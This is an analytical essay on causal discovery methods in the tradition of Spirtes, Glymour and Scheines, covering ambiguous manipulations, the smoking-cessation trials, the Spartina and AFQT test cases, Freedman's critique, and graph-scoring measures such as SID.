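The Manipulation Theorem does not apply to an intervention that reverses an arrow in the graph. For example, a graph based on cars driving on level roads has an arrow from engine to wheels, which implies that turning the wheels will not turn the engine. But the wheels do turn the engine when a car rolls downhill in gear, or when people push-start a car with a flat battery.

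A policy can also activate a connection that was inactive when the investigator collected the data, such as the one between a torch's battery and its bulb when the switch is off. If 70% of a batch of torches have charged batteries but all are switched off, the data don't show that switching them all on will light 70% of the bulbs.

If half the switches had been on, the search would have found that both the battery and the switch affect the bulb, and the investigator could have predicted the 70%. Spirtes and colleagues add that even this graph would not show that the battery matters only when the switch is on. The investigator would have to read that from the probabilities.

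Policies can do the same to social systems. Suppose a city assigns children to schools by lottery, so parents' ambitions don't affect which school a child attends. If the city later lets parents choose, ambition may matter a great deal, but data from the lottery years contain no information about how much.

### When one unit's outcome depends on the others

The book illustrates units that affect one another with an American policy debate. A research institute funded by car insurers related the death rate of car occupants to the length, weight and other features of their cars, and found higher rates in smaller cars. Others used the result to argue that federal plans for smaller cars would increase road deaths. But the risk in a small car depends partly on the size of the cars it might hit.

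The invented figures below show how badly this inference can fail. They give deaths in each type of car per 1,000 two-car collisions.

| | Other car is small | Other car is large | Average if half of all cars are large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Large car | 4 | 8 | 6 |

If half the cars are small and collisions happen at random, the average is 10 deaths per 1,000 cars. A forecaster who looks only at each car's own size will predict that replacing every large car with a small one raises the figure to 14. It falls to 8, because large cars no longer hit small ones. Small cars might still be more dangerous in other accidents, such as hitting a tree, so these figures do not settle whether the switch would reduce deaths overall, but they do show that the regression could not settle it either.

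The usual remedy is to choose a different unit. If each unit is a collision and the data include the sizes of both cars, the death rate for each combination of sizes can stay the same when the mix of cars changes. Vaccination raises a similar problem because an unvaccinated child is safer when other children are immune, so the unit may have to be a whole town. Rubin's theory, as the book presents it, has the same problem. A child's outcome under a treatment has no single value if it also depends on what treatment other children get, and Spirtes and colleagues assume that there is no such dependence.

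### Setting total cholesterol to medium

In all these cases the investigator could say what she meant to change, but sometimes even that is unclear. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes researchers who find that people with high cholesterol have more heart disease and recommend diets that lower cholesterol. They do not know that there are two kinds of cholesterol. In this hypothetical example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if one is high and the other low.

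| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Rate of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Heart disease affects 48.4% of this population and 60.9% of people with medium total cholesterol. A treatment could make everyone's total cholesterol medium by giving them high HDL and low LDL, which would lower the overall rate of heart disease to 10%, or by giving them low HDL and high LDL, which would raise it to 80%. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous because the value of the manipulated variable does not determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the outcome.

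A randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity. If its drug raised HDL and lowered LDL, the measured rate would be 10%, with no sign that reaching the same cholesterol level another way could be disastrous. A second trial with a different drug might give 80%. Pooling two such trials of equal size would give 45%, a rate that neither drug produces. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that hidden ambiguity may help explain why experiments sometimes disagree with surveys or fail to replicate.

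They consider several ways to answer the question about medium cholesterol. Without further knowledge, the most informative answer is to report both possibilities, 10% and 80%. Someone with an opinion about how the treatment works could weight them. If she thought it had a 90% chance of working through HDL, she would expect a rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%. Another option is to answer "can't tell". A trial would produce a single figure with no warning that it depends on the method, which is misleading.

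### Which predictions become "can't tell"

To see how ambiguity affects a causal search, Spirtes and Scheines add two diseases, the first influenced by HDL and the second by LDL. The researchers measure total cholesterol, heart disease and the two added diseases, but not HDL or LDL, and they allow for hidden common causes.

The only independence in the data is between the two diseases. Each is related to total cholesterol, so total cholesterol looks like a collider between them, and a standard search concludes that it causes neither. This would be right if HDL were an ordinary hidden common cause of the first disease and total cholesterol, because one could then change total cholesterol without changing HDL. But HDL is part of total cholesterol. The first disease affects 34% of the population. Setting total cholesterol to medium would raise that to 90% if HDL became high and lower it to 20%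 if LDL became high. The search predicts no effect, which is wrong in both cases.

Spirtes and Scheines compare this case with a second one that differs only in the rates of heart disease. In the second case, the rates are 10%, 30% and 80% for low, medium and high total cholesterol, whatever the mixture of HDL and LDL. The table shows what a search can predict in each case.

| Manipulation | Effect on | First case, no ambiguity assumed | First case, ambiguity allowed | Second case, no ambiguity assumed | Second case, ambiguity allowed |
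|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either disease | The other disease | None | None | None | None |
| Either disease | Total cholesterol or heart disease | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Total cholesterol | Either disease | None | Can't tell | None | Can't tell |
| Total cholesterol | Heart disease | Can't tell | Can't tell | Predictable | Predictable |
| Heart disease | Either disease | None | Can't tell | None | None |
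| Heart disease | Total cholesterol | Can't tell | Can't tell | None | None |

Allowing for ambiguity withdraws the false predictions about total cholesterol, but in the first case it also withdraws some true ones. Heart disease does not in fact cause the other two diseases, but in that case it has exactly the same independencies as total cholesterol, so the data cannot show which of the two is made up of hidden parts.

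In the second case, heart disease is independent of the other diseases once total cholesterol is fixed. The search can predict that setting total cholesterol to medium will give a 30% rate of heart disease, the same rate as among people who already have medium cholesterol. The method of intervening does not affect the rate of heart disease, but it still affects the other diseases.

This prediction conflicts with the theory's usual definition of faithfulness, because heart disease is independent of HDL and LDL given total cholesterol only when two of the probabilities happen to be equal. Spirtes and Scheines therefore relax faithfulness to permit this kind of equality. In their two cases, existing algorithms remain reliable if one interprets their output more cautiously. But if the two diseases are dependent, and become independent given some other measured variable, no simple reinterpretation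 of the output is both reliable and informative. In every such example they had examined, the data showed signs of the problem, but they had no general method for detecting it.

### Summary variables with a definite effect

Like total cholesterol, many variables in medicine and the social sciences can be changed in several ways that may have different effects. In 2008 the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman raised this problem with studies of how many deaths obesity causes. People can lose weight by exercising, eating less or having surgery, and these may have different effects on their risk of death even if they all reach the same weight. A question about the effect of body mass index is too vague until someone names the intervention.

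One response is to build the summary variable from the effects. In work on causal feature learning from the mid-2010s, Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona grouped detailed states together when intervening to produce any of them would have the same effect on the outcome. In the second cholesterol case, this procedure would group the two medium combinations and keep the others separate, which gives total cholesterol. In the first case, all four combinations lead to different rates of heart disease, so any summary would lose information. The right grouping also depends on the outcome. For the disease that HDL influences, only the HDL level matters, so total cholesterol is a poor summary in both cases.

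Researchers have also studied when a whole model in summary variables agrees with a more detailed one. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein, Sebastian Weichwald and colleagues gave conditions under which intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. A more basic difficulty is that an ordinary causal model treats every variable as something one could set separately, but nobody can set HDL, LDL and their total to values that do not add up. In 2023, Sander Beckers, Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock extended causal models to include such constraints.

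Exact agreement is probably rare. Yuchen Zhu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the effect of changing an aggregate is usually defined only once we specify how its parts are changed, and that this choice can even determine whether a relationship looks confounded. They also found a favourable case, where the intervention produces the same mixture of detailed states that already occurs at that value of the aggregate. Among people with medium cholesterol, 27% have high HDL and 73% have high LDL. A treatment that preserved those proportions would give a rate of 0.27 × 10% + 0.73 × 80%, or about 61%, matching the survey. But few drugs or diets are likely to reproduce the existing mixture, and a useful one would be designed to change it.

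### Trials of advice to stop smoking

The book's real-world example of a mistaken target is smoking. By 1979 the US Surgeon General was attributing 85% of lung cancer deaths to cigarettes, based on surveys. Randomised trials of programmes to help people quit then gave disappointing results. Spirtes and colleagues took these results as evidence of "how very bad" expectations based on uncontrolled observation had been. They thought forecasters had arguably misjudged which variables the intervention would directly change.

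In the first trial, Rose and colleagues in Britain recruited 1,445 male smokers aged 40 to 59 who were at high risk of heart and lung disease, and gave about half of them advice to stop. After a year the advised men reported smoking a quarter as much as the others, and over ten years the net reduction averaged 53%. These were the deaths after ten years:

| | Advised to stop | Normal care |
|---|---|---|
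| Men in group | 714 | 731 |
| Deaths from lung cancer | 18 | 24 |
| Deaths from coronary heart disease | 49 | 62 |
| Deaths from other cancers | 28 | 12 |
| All deaths | 123 | 128 |

The second was the American Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, or MRFIT. *Multiple risk factor intervention trial. Risk factor changes and mortality results* (MRFIT Research Group, 1982) reported on 12,866 men aged 35 to 57 at high risk of heart disease. Half received counselling about smoking, dietary advice to lower their cholesterol, and drugs if they had high blood pressure. The rest went to their usual doctors. After an average of seven years, coronary heart disease had killed 17.9 per 1,000 men in the programme and 19.3 per 1,000 in usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Total deaths were slightly higher in the programme, at 41.2 per 1,000 against 40.4. According to the book,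 the programme group also had more deaths from lung cancer.

MRFIT was a poor test of what happens when people stop smoking, because it changed several things at once. The researchers' preferred explanation was that the counselling and diet may have helped some men while the blood pressure drugs harmed others. In the graph, the policy variable had arrows to smoking, diet and medication, and the trial measured their combined effect. The men in usual care also reduced their risk factors, which narrowed the difference between the groups.

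Even a programme that targets only smoking manipulates the advice people receive, and they decide whether to follow it. Spirtes and colleagues suggest that the men who cut down may have been mostly those whose lungs were already in poor health. Suppose that a fifth of smokers have early damage and a 20% risk of lung cancer whether or not they quit, while the others have a 4% risk if they continue and 1% if they quit. The overall rate is 7.2%, and it would fall to 4.8% if everyone quit. But if a programme persuaded only those with early damage to quit, the rate would remain 7.2%, even though smoking causes cancer.

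That point about prediction is sound, but it does not seem to explain MRFIT. In *Lung cancer mortality after 16 years in MRFIT participants*, Shaten, Kuller and colleagues looked for the source of the excess in lung cancer and found the greatest difference between the groups among the heaviest smokers who had not quit for good by the second year. If the programme had mainly persuaded men with damaged lungs to stop, one would expect the men who kept smoking to be healthier in the programme group than in usual care. They found no initial differences between these two groups of continuing smokers that could account for the result.

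### What longer follow-up found

The book's reading of these trials has not held up well, and part of it was wrong from the start. In the trial by Rose and colleagues, 17.2% of the men encouraged to quit smoking died, compared with 17.5% of the others, yet the book says the encouraged men "suffered higher mortality". They did have more deaths from cancers other than lung cancer, but the excess was unrelated to whether men had changed their smoking, and the investigators thought chance was the more likely explanation.

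The trial was too small to rule out an effect of advice on lung cancer or to contradict the forecasts based on surveys. The advised men had 23% fewer lung cancer deaths per head, but with only 42 deaths, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 58% fewer to 40% more. Even if cutting cigarettes by 53% immediately cut lung cancer by 53%, the result would fall inside that interval.

The MRFIT result is harder to dismiss. After about 16 years, at the end of 1990, 135 men in the programme group and 117 in usual care had died of lung cancer. After adjustment for age and cigarettes smoked, the rate was 17% higher in the programme group, with a 95% interval from 8% lower to 51% higher. Shaten and colleagues tested several explanations, including that preventing heart attacks had left more men alive to develop cancer, but none fitted the data. They concluded that the excess was due to chance and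 that a trial would need more sustained quitting and longer follow-up to detect a benefit. They may be right, but the excess never reversed, and a prediction that the programme would substantially reduce lung cancer deaths within 16 years would have been wrong.

The unfavourable mortality trend among men with high blood pressure had reversed by 10.5 years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial* (2010). Possible reasons include the delay before lower risk reduces deaths and a change in how the programme used diuretics. The second would fit the idea that the original treatment had affected more than the researchers intended.

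Stronger evidence about smoking came from the Lung Health Study, which enrolled 5,887 smokers with signs of obstructed airways at ten clinics. Two-thirds of them could join an intensive 12-week programme to stop smoking (*Persistence of the effect of the Lung Health Study (LHS) smoking intervention*). After 14.5 years, the annual death rate was 8.8 per 1,000 in the programme group and 10.4 in usual care (Innovations Report, *14-year study finds that quitting smoking adds years to life*). The programme reduced the death rate by about 15%, even though nearly four out of five people in it continued to smoke (AAFP, *Tips from Other Journals*).

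The study also compared quitters with other participants, regardless of group. Quitters died at a rate of 6.0 per 1,000 a year and the others at 11.0. This comparison is not randomised, and quitters may differ from other smokers in other ways, so it is the kind of evidence distrusted in the book. But the randomised result does not suggest that the comparison exaggerated the benefit of quitting. If the programme saved 1.6 lives per 1,000 each year and only the fifth or so who quit benefited, then quitting saved about 8 lives per 1,000 quitters each year, more than the difference of 5 in the direct comparison. The calculation is crude, partly because people who quit for a while may have benefited too.

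EMJ's *Quitting smoking adds years to life, study confirms* reports a randomised trial of a quitting programme, published in 2025, that found a lasting reduction in mortality after 32.5 years. These figures are for deaths from all causes, so they do not directly answer the question about lung cancer, but they do contradict the broader impression from 1993 that helping smokers to quit had no benefit a trial could detect.

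### When people respond to the policy itself

Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that models fitted to past data do not reliably predict the effects of new economic policies, because people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. When the policy changes, their expectations change too, and relationships that were stable under the old policy may no longer hold.

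The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and that each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point, because firms mistake rising prices for rising demand and hire more workers. For years inflation has varied between 0% and 4%, and people have always expected 2%. In the data, unemployment was 6% when inflation was 0% and 4% when inflation was 4%. A government that raises inflation permanently to 6% might predict that unemployment will fall to 3%. It may at first, but once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment will return to 5% because none of the inflation is unexpected.

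The forecast fails for two reasons described earlier in this section. The forecaster has misidentified the policy's targets, because the policy acts on expectations as well as on inflation. She also could not have learned from the data that expectations mattered, because they never varied, just as nobody can learn that batteries matter by looking only at torches that are switched off.

Causal prediction is still possible despite the critique. One can add expected inflation to the graph, with an arrow to it from the policy variable. The probability of unemployment given both actual and expected inflation can be invariant, even though its probability given inflation alone is not. The investigator then has to supply a new factor for expectations, just as she had to supply one for how a cigarette tax would change smoking. Unemployment would be 5% if people came to expect 6% inflation, but 4%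 if they expected only 4% inflation. Surveys of expectations or earlier changes of policy might help her choose between these figures, but data from a single policy regime would not.

This reply works only for responses that somebody has foreseen, though sometimes it is enough to foresee the kind of response without knowing its size. In the earlier example of a smoking ban, the forecast of a 1.8% cancer rate assumed that 40% of people would continue to drink. If the ban raised that share to half, the rate would be 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 1% = 2%. Even if everyone drank, it would be 3%, still below the present 5.76%. The investigator could therefore predict that the ban would reduce cancer without knowing how many people would start drinking, as long as drinking was the only other thing the ban changed.

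## The book's own test cases and its critics

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines also tried their search programs on real data. Several of their examples came from studies that had used regression, the usual statistical method for identifying influences on an outcome, and they argued that regression had misled the investigators. The philosopher Paul Humphreys and the statistician David Freedman were unconvinced, and wrote in *The Grand Leap*, a 1996 review reprinted in Collier, Sekhon and Stark (2009), that the book's advocates had "no real success stories to report".

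The book's objection to regression follows from d-separation. Multiple regression counts a variable as an influence if it remains correlated with the outcome when every other measured variable is held fixed. But if the outcome and another variable both affect a third, the third is a collider, and holding it fixed opens a path between the other two. Spirtes and colleagues simulated a system in which two variables directly affect Y, and a third is an effect of both Y and a fourth. In all twenty samples of 5,000 cases, regression selected all four variables. PC selected only the two direct causes.

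The book reports an experiment on Spartina, a salt-marsh grass. With real data, someone has to do an experiment to find the right answer, which the programmer of a simulation already knows.

### Acidity and the growth of Spartina

For a 1979 thesis, Linthurst collected five samples of grass and soil at each of nine sites on the Cape Fear Estuary in North Carolina. For each of the 45 samples, Linthurst weighed the grass and measured 14 other variables, including soil acidity (pH), salinity and the concentrations of several minerals. Linthurst wanted to find out which of these variables most affected growth, so that a greenhouse experiment could test them.

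John Rawlings used these data as the main example in a 1988 textbook on regression. Different versions of the method gave different answers:

| Method | Variables linked to growth |
|---|---|
| Regression on all 14 variables | Potassium, copper |
| Two stepwise regressions, which add or drop variables automatically | pH, magnesium, calcium, copper |
| Regression on one variable at a time | pH, buffer acidity, calcium, zinc, ammonium |
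| PC and FCI | pH |

Rawlings reported that "none of the results was satisfying to the biologist" and warned against using regression to rank closely correlated variables by importance.

The search algorithms can sometimes separate such variables. Buffer acidity, another measure of the soil's acidity, has a correlation of −0.95 with pH, and both are strongly correlated with growth. With pH held fixed, the correlation between buffer acidity and growth falls from −0.73 to about 0.01, but with buffer acidity held fixed, the correlation between pH and growth is still about 0.36. PC therefore deletes the edge from buffer acidity to growth and keeps the one from pH. Spirtes and colleagues found that pH was the only variable with an edge to growth at significance levels of 5%, 10% and 20%.

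They also argued that a hidden common cause of pH and growth was unlikely. If there were one, pH would be a collider, and variables connected with pH, such as calcium, should be correlated with growth when pH is held fixed. But holding pH fixed reduces calcium's correlation with growth from 0.64 to about −0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero in 45 samples.

Spirtes and colleagues therefore predicted that, at the levels of acidity found in the marsh, changing any of the other 13 variables within its observed range would not affect growth. They called this inference "a little risky". For example, acidity might affect Spartina in the marsh mainly by helping or harming competing plants, which a greenhouse would not contain.

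### What the greenhouse experiment showed

Linthurst took Spartina from a creek bank and grew it in a greenhouse at pH 4, 6 and 8. At each pH there were four levels of salinity (15, 25, 35 and 45 parts per thousand), with and without aeration. Aeration made no difference. Acidity affected growth at every level of salinity, but salinity affected growth only at pH 6.

This agrees with the prediction because salinity had little effect in the greenhouse at pH 4 and 8, the levels closest to those in the marsh. Most marsh samples had a pH below 5 or above 7, and none was between 5.6 and 7.1. Their salinity ranged only from 24 to 38.

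The greenhouse results suggest that salinity matters at pH 6, but the graph does not show this. Someone who relied on the graph would expect salinity to remain irrelevant after the soil was treated to make it nearly neutral. As with the torches that were all switched off, the data contained almost no cases in which the connection was active. Spirtes and colleagues therefore said that the experiment "partly confirms" their analysis and that the result does not extend to nearly neutral soil.

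Glymour (1998), in *What Went Wrong*, made the stronger claim that the search had correctly predicted the experiment "contrary both to regression results and expert opinion". Linthurst's thesis had reported the experiment 14 years before the book came out, so the prediction came after the result. The prediction also did not contradict all the regressions, since none of them linked salinity to growth and only the regression on all 14 variables missed acidity. PC differed from the remaining regressions mainly in excluding calcium, magnesium, copper and zinc, which Linthurst's experiment did not vary separately.

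The correlations printed in the book also cast doubt on some of those exclusions. If pH is the only direct cause of growth, and growth affects none of the other variables, those variables should all be independent of growth once pH is held fixed. But with pH fixed, magnesium, sodium and potassium have correlations with growth of about −0.38, −0.38 and −0.34, all significant at the 5% level. PC removed their edges because it drops an edge after a single test that finds no dependence. The plain correlations of sodium and potassium with growth were not significant, and magnesium's correlation disappeared when calcium was held fixed.

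The finished graph therefore implies independencies that the data contradict. Spirtes and Zhang's later procedure checks for this problem and might have returned "unknown" here. Small samples make such errors likely. With 45 independent cases, a test at the 5% level misses a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time, and five samples from the same site are probably not independent.

### The Armed Forces test

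The Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) gave American recruits a score that was a weighted sum of their scores on several component tests. The book uses data from 6,224 people on the AFQT and seven other tests to work out which of the seven are components. Given only the data and the fact that the AFQT score does not cause the other scores, PC correctly identified the components as arithmetical reasoning, numerical operations and word knowledge.

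Someone had mistakenly told the authors that all seven tests were components, and they first learned otherwise from their search. This is good evidence that the method can find something its users do not expect. But it tested whether a search can recover a known formula, and nobody intervened.

Spirtes and colleagues said that regression could not solve this problem because all seven tests had significant coefficients. Freedman (1997), in *From Association to Causation via Regression*, ran the regression and got a different result:

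| Test | Coefficient | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Word knowledge | 1.17 | Yes |
| Arithmetical reasoning | 1.03 | Yes |
| Numerical operations | 0.24 | Yes |
| Mathematical knowledge | −0.24 | Yes |
| General science | −0.13 | Yes |
| Mechanical comprehension | 0.03 | No |
| Electronics information | −0.03 | No |

The three positive significant coefficients belong to the three real components. Glymour's later description of the regression agrees with Freedman's, so the book's statement appears to be a mistake. Glymour points out that a component could have a negative coefficient, so regression alone does not settle the question. Freedman answers that test designers seldom subtract one ability from another, and that anyone who knew the field would therefore have guessed correctly.

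The search also looks less decisive in Glymour's account than in the book. When the program was set to exclude hidden variables, it selected four tests. When it was set to allow hidden variables, it selected the right three but joined each to the AFQT with a double-headed arrow, which would mean that none of them influenced the AFQT score. Glymour reached the correct answer by relying on the edges and discounting the arrowheads, because the program was known to produce too many arrowheads.

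Freedman had similar trouble with TETRAD, the authors' software. Without prior information, it made the AFQT a cause of its own components. With that information, it returned a causal cycle from mechanical comprehension to arithmetical reasoning, word knowledge, general science, and back to mechanical comprehension, although the theory behind the program does not allow cycles. The edges to the AFQT were right, but many of the directions were wrong, and predicting the effect of an intervention requires both to be right.

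### Why students leave college

In *What Do College Ranking Data Tell Us About Student Retention*, Druzdzel and Glymour (1995) used the same software to study why so many American students failed to graduate. Their data came from the magazine *U.S. News and World Report*, which had surveyed 204 universities for its college rankings in 1992 and 1993. They chose eight of more than 100 variables. Removing incomplete records and outliers left 170 universities for 1992 and 159 for 1993.

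They allowed for hidden common causes and gave the program a plausible causal order. Spending per student, faculty salaries and the student-teacher ratio came first, then admissions, then the test scores and school records of new students, and finally the graduation rate. In nearly every graph, the average test score was directly connected to the graduation rate, and the connections from spending, salaries and the student-teacher ratio ran through the test score.

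Druzdzel and Glymour predicted that a university could improve its graduation rate by becoming more selective, but that changing salaries, class sizes or spending would have no direct short-term effect. In the 1993 data, each extra point on their scale of average test scores was associated with a graduation rate 1.9 percentage points higher.

Their published correlations support only part of this conclusion. When test scores are held fixed, the correlation between spending and graduation in 1993 falls from 0.55 to 0.09, as they said it should. But the correlation between salaries and graduation falls only from 0.63 to 0.30, and with 159 universities, a remaining correlation that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The program reported a hidden common cause of salaries and graduation at the 5% level, but the connection disappeared at the stricter 1% level. These results are too weak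 to fully support their statement that the graduation rate was independent of all the other variables given test scores.

The paper reports no intervention, and recommends that each university first check the pattern in its own records. Glymour wrote three years later that the prediction "was confirmed at Carnegie Mellon University", but did not say what the university had changed or how much the drop-out rate had fallen. Even a clear success at one university would not show what would happen if all universities became more selective. Students turned away by one university may enrol at another, so the national graduation rate might not rise.

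### Do the assumptions do all the work?

Cartwright's main target was the causal Markov condition, while Humphreys and Freedman were more concerned with what the programs could learn from actual data. *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search* (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, 1997) and *In search of the philosopher's stone* (Korb and Wallace, 1997) answered the review in the journal that had published it. Humphreys and Freedman responded in 1999 that these arguments had not changed their position. Glymour's 1998 article defends the search methods in general terms, and readers can compare it with Freedman's objections.

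Freedman's central objection is that the book obtains causation "not by mathematical proof but by mathematical assumption". He illustrates this with two systems that produce identical data. In the first, X and Z are independent causes of Y. In the second, Y causes both X and Z. That alone would give X and Z a covariance of 1/3, but a hidden influence that raises one and lowers the other contributes −1/3, so they are again independent. PC returns X → Y ← Z for both systems, which is correct for the first and backwards for the second.

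The second system violates faithfulness because two influences cancel exactly, so it is not a counterexample to the book's theorems, which explicitly assume faithfulness. Glymour complains that sceptics demand a method that finds the truth in every logically possible circumstance, a standard that ordinary statistical tests do not meet either. This is a good reply to the charge that the conclusions are built into the assumptions. The Markov condition and faithfulness contain nothing specific to acidity or grass, and the same assumptions applied to different data would have given a different graph.

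Freedman's criticism is stronger when applied to particular studies, because Glymour's reply does not show that the assumptions hold in any of them. One of the book's examples is a regression by Michael Timberlake and Kirk Williams, who concluded from data on 72 countries that foreign investment promotes dictatorship. The search algorithm removed the edge between the two, and Spirtes and colleagues used FCI to conclude that investment had no influence on dictatorship at all.

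The removal depended on treating a correlation of −0.175 as zero. Freedman notes that the test for this assumes that the countries are a random sample from some larger set and that the variables are normally distributed, and the book defends neither assumption. When he set the correlation to exactly zero and reran the regression, the estimated effect of investment rose from 0.23 to 0.44. So a zero correlation is compatible with a substantial effect, unless one assumes faithfulness.

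Spirtes and colleagues later said in *Automated Search for Causal Relations* that they did not consider their alternative "particularly well supported", only at least as well supported as the regression. That is a reasonable use of the example, which shows that the data do not establish the original claim but does not establish the opposite.

### Guarantees for infinite samples

Freedman also objected that the method needs exact independence. If a correlation that should be zero is really 0.00001, a hidden common cause might account for the whole association the investigator wants to explain, and no realistic sample could distinguish that correlation from zero.

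Glymour replied that small departures from independence need not matter. Suppose A and B both cause C, and C causes D. If C and D also have a weak hidden common cause, the search may miss it, but the estimated effect of C on D will still be nearly right as long as A or B is strongly associated with C. He is right about a weak hidden cause, but Freedman was worried about a strong one whose influence is nearly cancelled by something else.

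Freedman credited this argument to Robins. Robins, Spirtes, Scheines and Larry Wasserman later supported it by proving that these search methods are not uniformly consistent.

Freedman was wrong, however, to suggest that the algorithms would at best find one of the graphs compatible with the data, and that it therefore made little sense to call them consistent. PC returns a pattern rather than a single graph. Under faithfulness, the data determine this pattern, so a method can be consistent for it.

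The two sides also disagreed about simulations. Glymour cited them as evidence that the programs rarely add false edges in samples of reasonable size. Freedman accepted that the algorithms did very well in simulations, but pointed out that the computer generates the data according to the algorithms' own assumptions. The simulations therefore help show how large a sample the method needs when its assumptions are true, but not how often those assumptions are true in real cases such as marsh grass or universities.

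### Background knowledge

Humphreys and Freedman inaccurately described the book as claiming to discover causes "with no need for subject-matter knowledge". The programs accept background knowledge, and the book states the prior information it used in the AFQT example. Druzdzel and Glymour likewise stated the order they had assumed.

One of Freedman's more specific complaints is better founded. The book reanalyses a study of 1,766 American women by Ronald Rindfuss and colleagues, who had asked whether education delays a woman's first child or early motherhood cuts short her education. According to the book, the program assumed that education and age at first birth did not cause the other variables. Freedman says the actual run assumed more about the causal order, including that smoking before age 16 did not cause any of the background variables, such as race or region.

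Freedman also found that the authors had reversed some signs when they entered the data. In their figures, women who had smoked early had their first child about two years later than similar non-smokers, but in the correct figures they had it nearly a year earlier. When Freedman ran the program with only the published background information, it returned a graph in which race and religion caused the region where a woman grew up. Spirtes and colleagues later reported a similar failure of their own, in which PC concluded from data on cars that fuel economy causes a car's weight and horsepower. They called this conclusion "clearly false".

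A user who knows enough about the subject can rule out such arrows in advance, so these examples do not show that the search is worthless. But when nobody knows the subject well, as with many genes, an equally absurd arrow could go unnoticed.

### The dispute over success stories

The book's running example, smoking and lung cancer, added to the dispute. Freedman thought the authors doubted the evidence that smoking causes cancer, although he noticed that the book also says it does. Their harshest remarks were about the epidemiologists' arguments, which they called "an intellectual disgrace". Freedman replied that those arguments were imperfect but compelling together, and that the authors had never applied their algorithms to the smoking data. Both points are fair. The book's smoking graphs are hypothetical, so they illustrate the theory but provide no evidence that it works.

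Glymour answered the charge that there were no successes by listing five applications. Two were the Spartina and college studies. The others were a recalibration that halved the errors of an instrument on a Swedish satellite, several models in biology, and forecasts of exchange rates and corn prices that did at least as well as standard methods. The satellite result was useful, but successful price forecasts show only that a model predicts well when nobody intervenes, and regression can often do that too.

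A later example comes closer to what the critics had asked for. Carnegie Mellon ran an online course in which students could do voluntary exercises or print out the text, which meant missing the exercises. FCI's graph for the 2002 class predicted that discouraging printing and encouraging the exercises would raise final grades. In 2003 the teachers advised students accordingly, and many changed their habits. *Automated Search for Causal Relations* reports that the new class's graph was as expected after such an intervention. But Spirtes and colleagues give no figure for the change in grades, and they compared two different years without randomising anyone.

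Pearl believes that Freedman eventually moved towards causal models. In *David Freedman, Statistics, and Structural Equation Models* (2015), on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, he recalls exchanging more than 200 emails with Freedman and dates the change to about 1994, when Freedman began to accept the do-operator. This is Pearl's account, and it concerns only how to calculate an effect from a given model, so Freedman could accept that calculation and still doubt that a computer search had found the right model.

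In his 1997 article, Freedman left the question open. He wrote that if investigators had often checked causal models against the results of interventions, "the balance of argument might be very different". There was little evidence of this kind in the 1990s.

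## Predictions compared with later experiments

Since the 1990s, researchers have run many evaluations of search methods, but most compare the learned graph with one that experts already accept, without carrying out any interventions. A method can do well on such a comparison and still predict the effects of interventions poorly.

### Scoring a graph and scoring a forecast

The usual score for a learned graph is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of learned arrows that also appear in the reference graph, and recall is the fraction of the reference graph's arrows that the method found.

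F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect match scores 1. Another common measure, the structural Hamming distance, counts the edges that differ between the two graphs. Both measures weight every edge equally, although a missing edge may make anywhere from zero to several predictions wrong.

Peters and Bühlmann proposed the structural intervention distance in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013). SID counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the learned graph would give the wrong effect of the first on the second. It treats the reference graph as true and assumes that the forecaster adjusts for the manipulated variable's parents in the learned graph, as IDA does.

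Take the invented population in which drinking affects smoking and both affect cancer. The correct forecast for a smoking ban is a cancer rate of 1.8%. Suppose two searches each miss one of the three arrows:

| Arrow missing from the learned graph | F1 | SID | Forecast, adjusting for smoking's parents | Forecast from the Manipulation Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking → cancer | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
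| Drinking → smoking | 0.8 | 2 | 1.5% | 1.8% |

F1 is the same for both graphs. The graph without drinking → cancer has the better SID, because a forecaster using it would adjust for drinking. But someone who applied the Manipulation Theorem to that graph would use the cancer rate given smoking, without adjusting for drinking, and get the wrong answer. Applying the theorem to the other graph would give the right answer. The two calculations agree when the graph is correct but can differ when it is wrong, so SID depends on how the forecaster uses the graph as well as on the graph itself.

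SID also changes if the learned and reference graphs are swapped. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) shows that averaging the two values still does not produce a proper distance. In simulations, Peters and Bühlmann found that getting a low SID takes more data than the structural Hamming distance would suggest.

Of these measures, SID comes closest to assessing prediction. But computing it requires only a reference graph, and any mistakes in that graph affect the score. Testing a forecast requires comparing it with data from the manipulated system.

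### Signalling proteins in immune cells

In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, Sachs and colleagues (2005) measured 11 signalling molecules, mostly proteins, in thousands of individual human T cells under nine conditions. Some conditions stimulated the cells generally, and others used a drug to activate or block a particular molecule. The researchers then used a program that took the drugs' targets into account to search for networks that fitted the data without too many arrows.

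The researchers kept the 17 arrows that appeared in at least 85% of 500 high-scoring networks. Biologists already considered 15 of these connections well established, and earlier papers had reported the other two. One of the 15 arrows pointed the wrong way, and the search missed three established connections.

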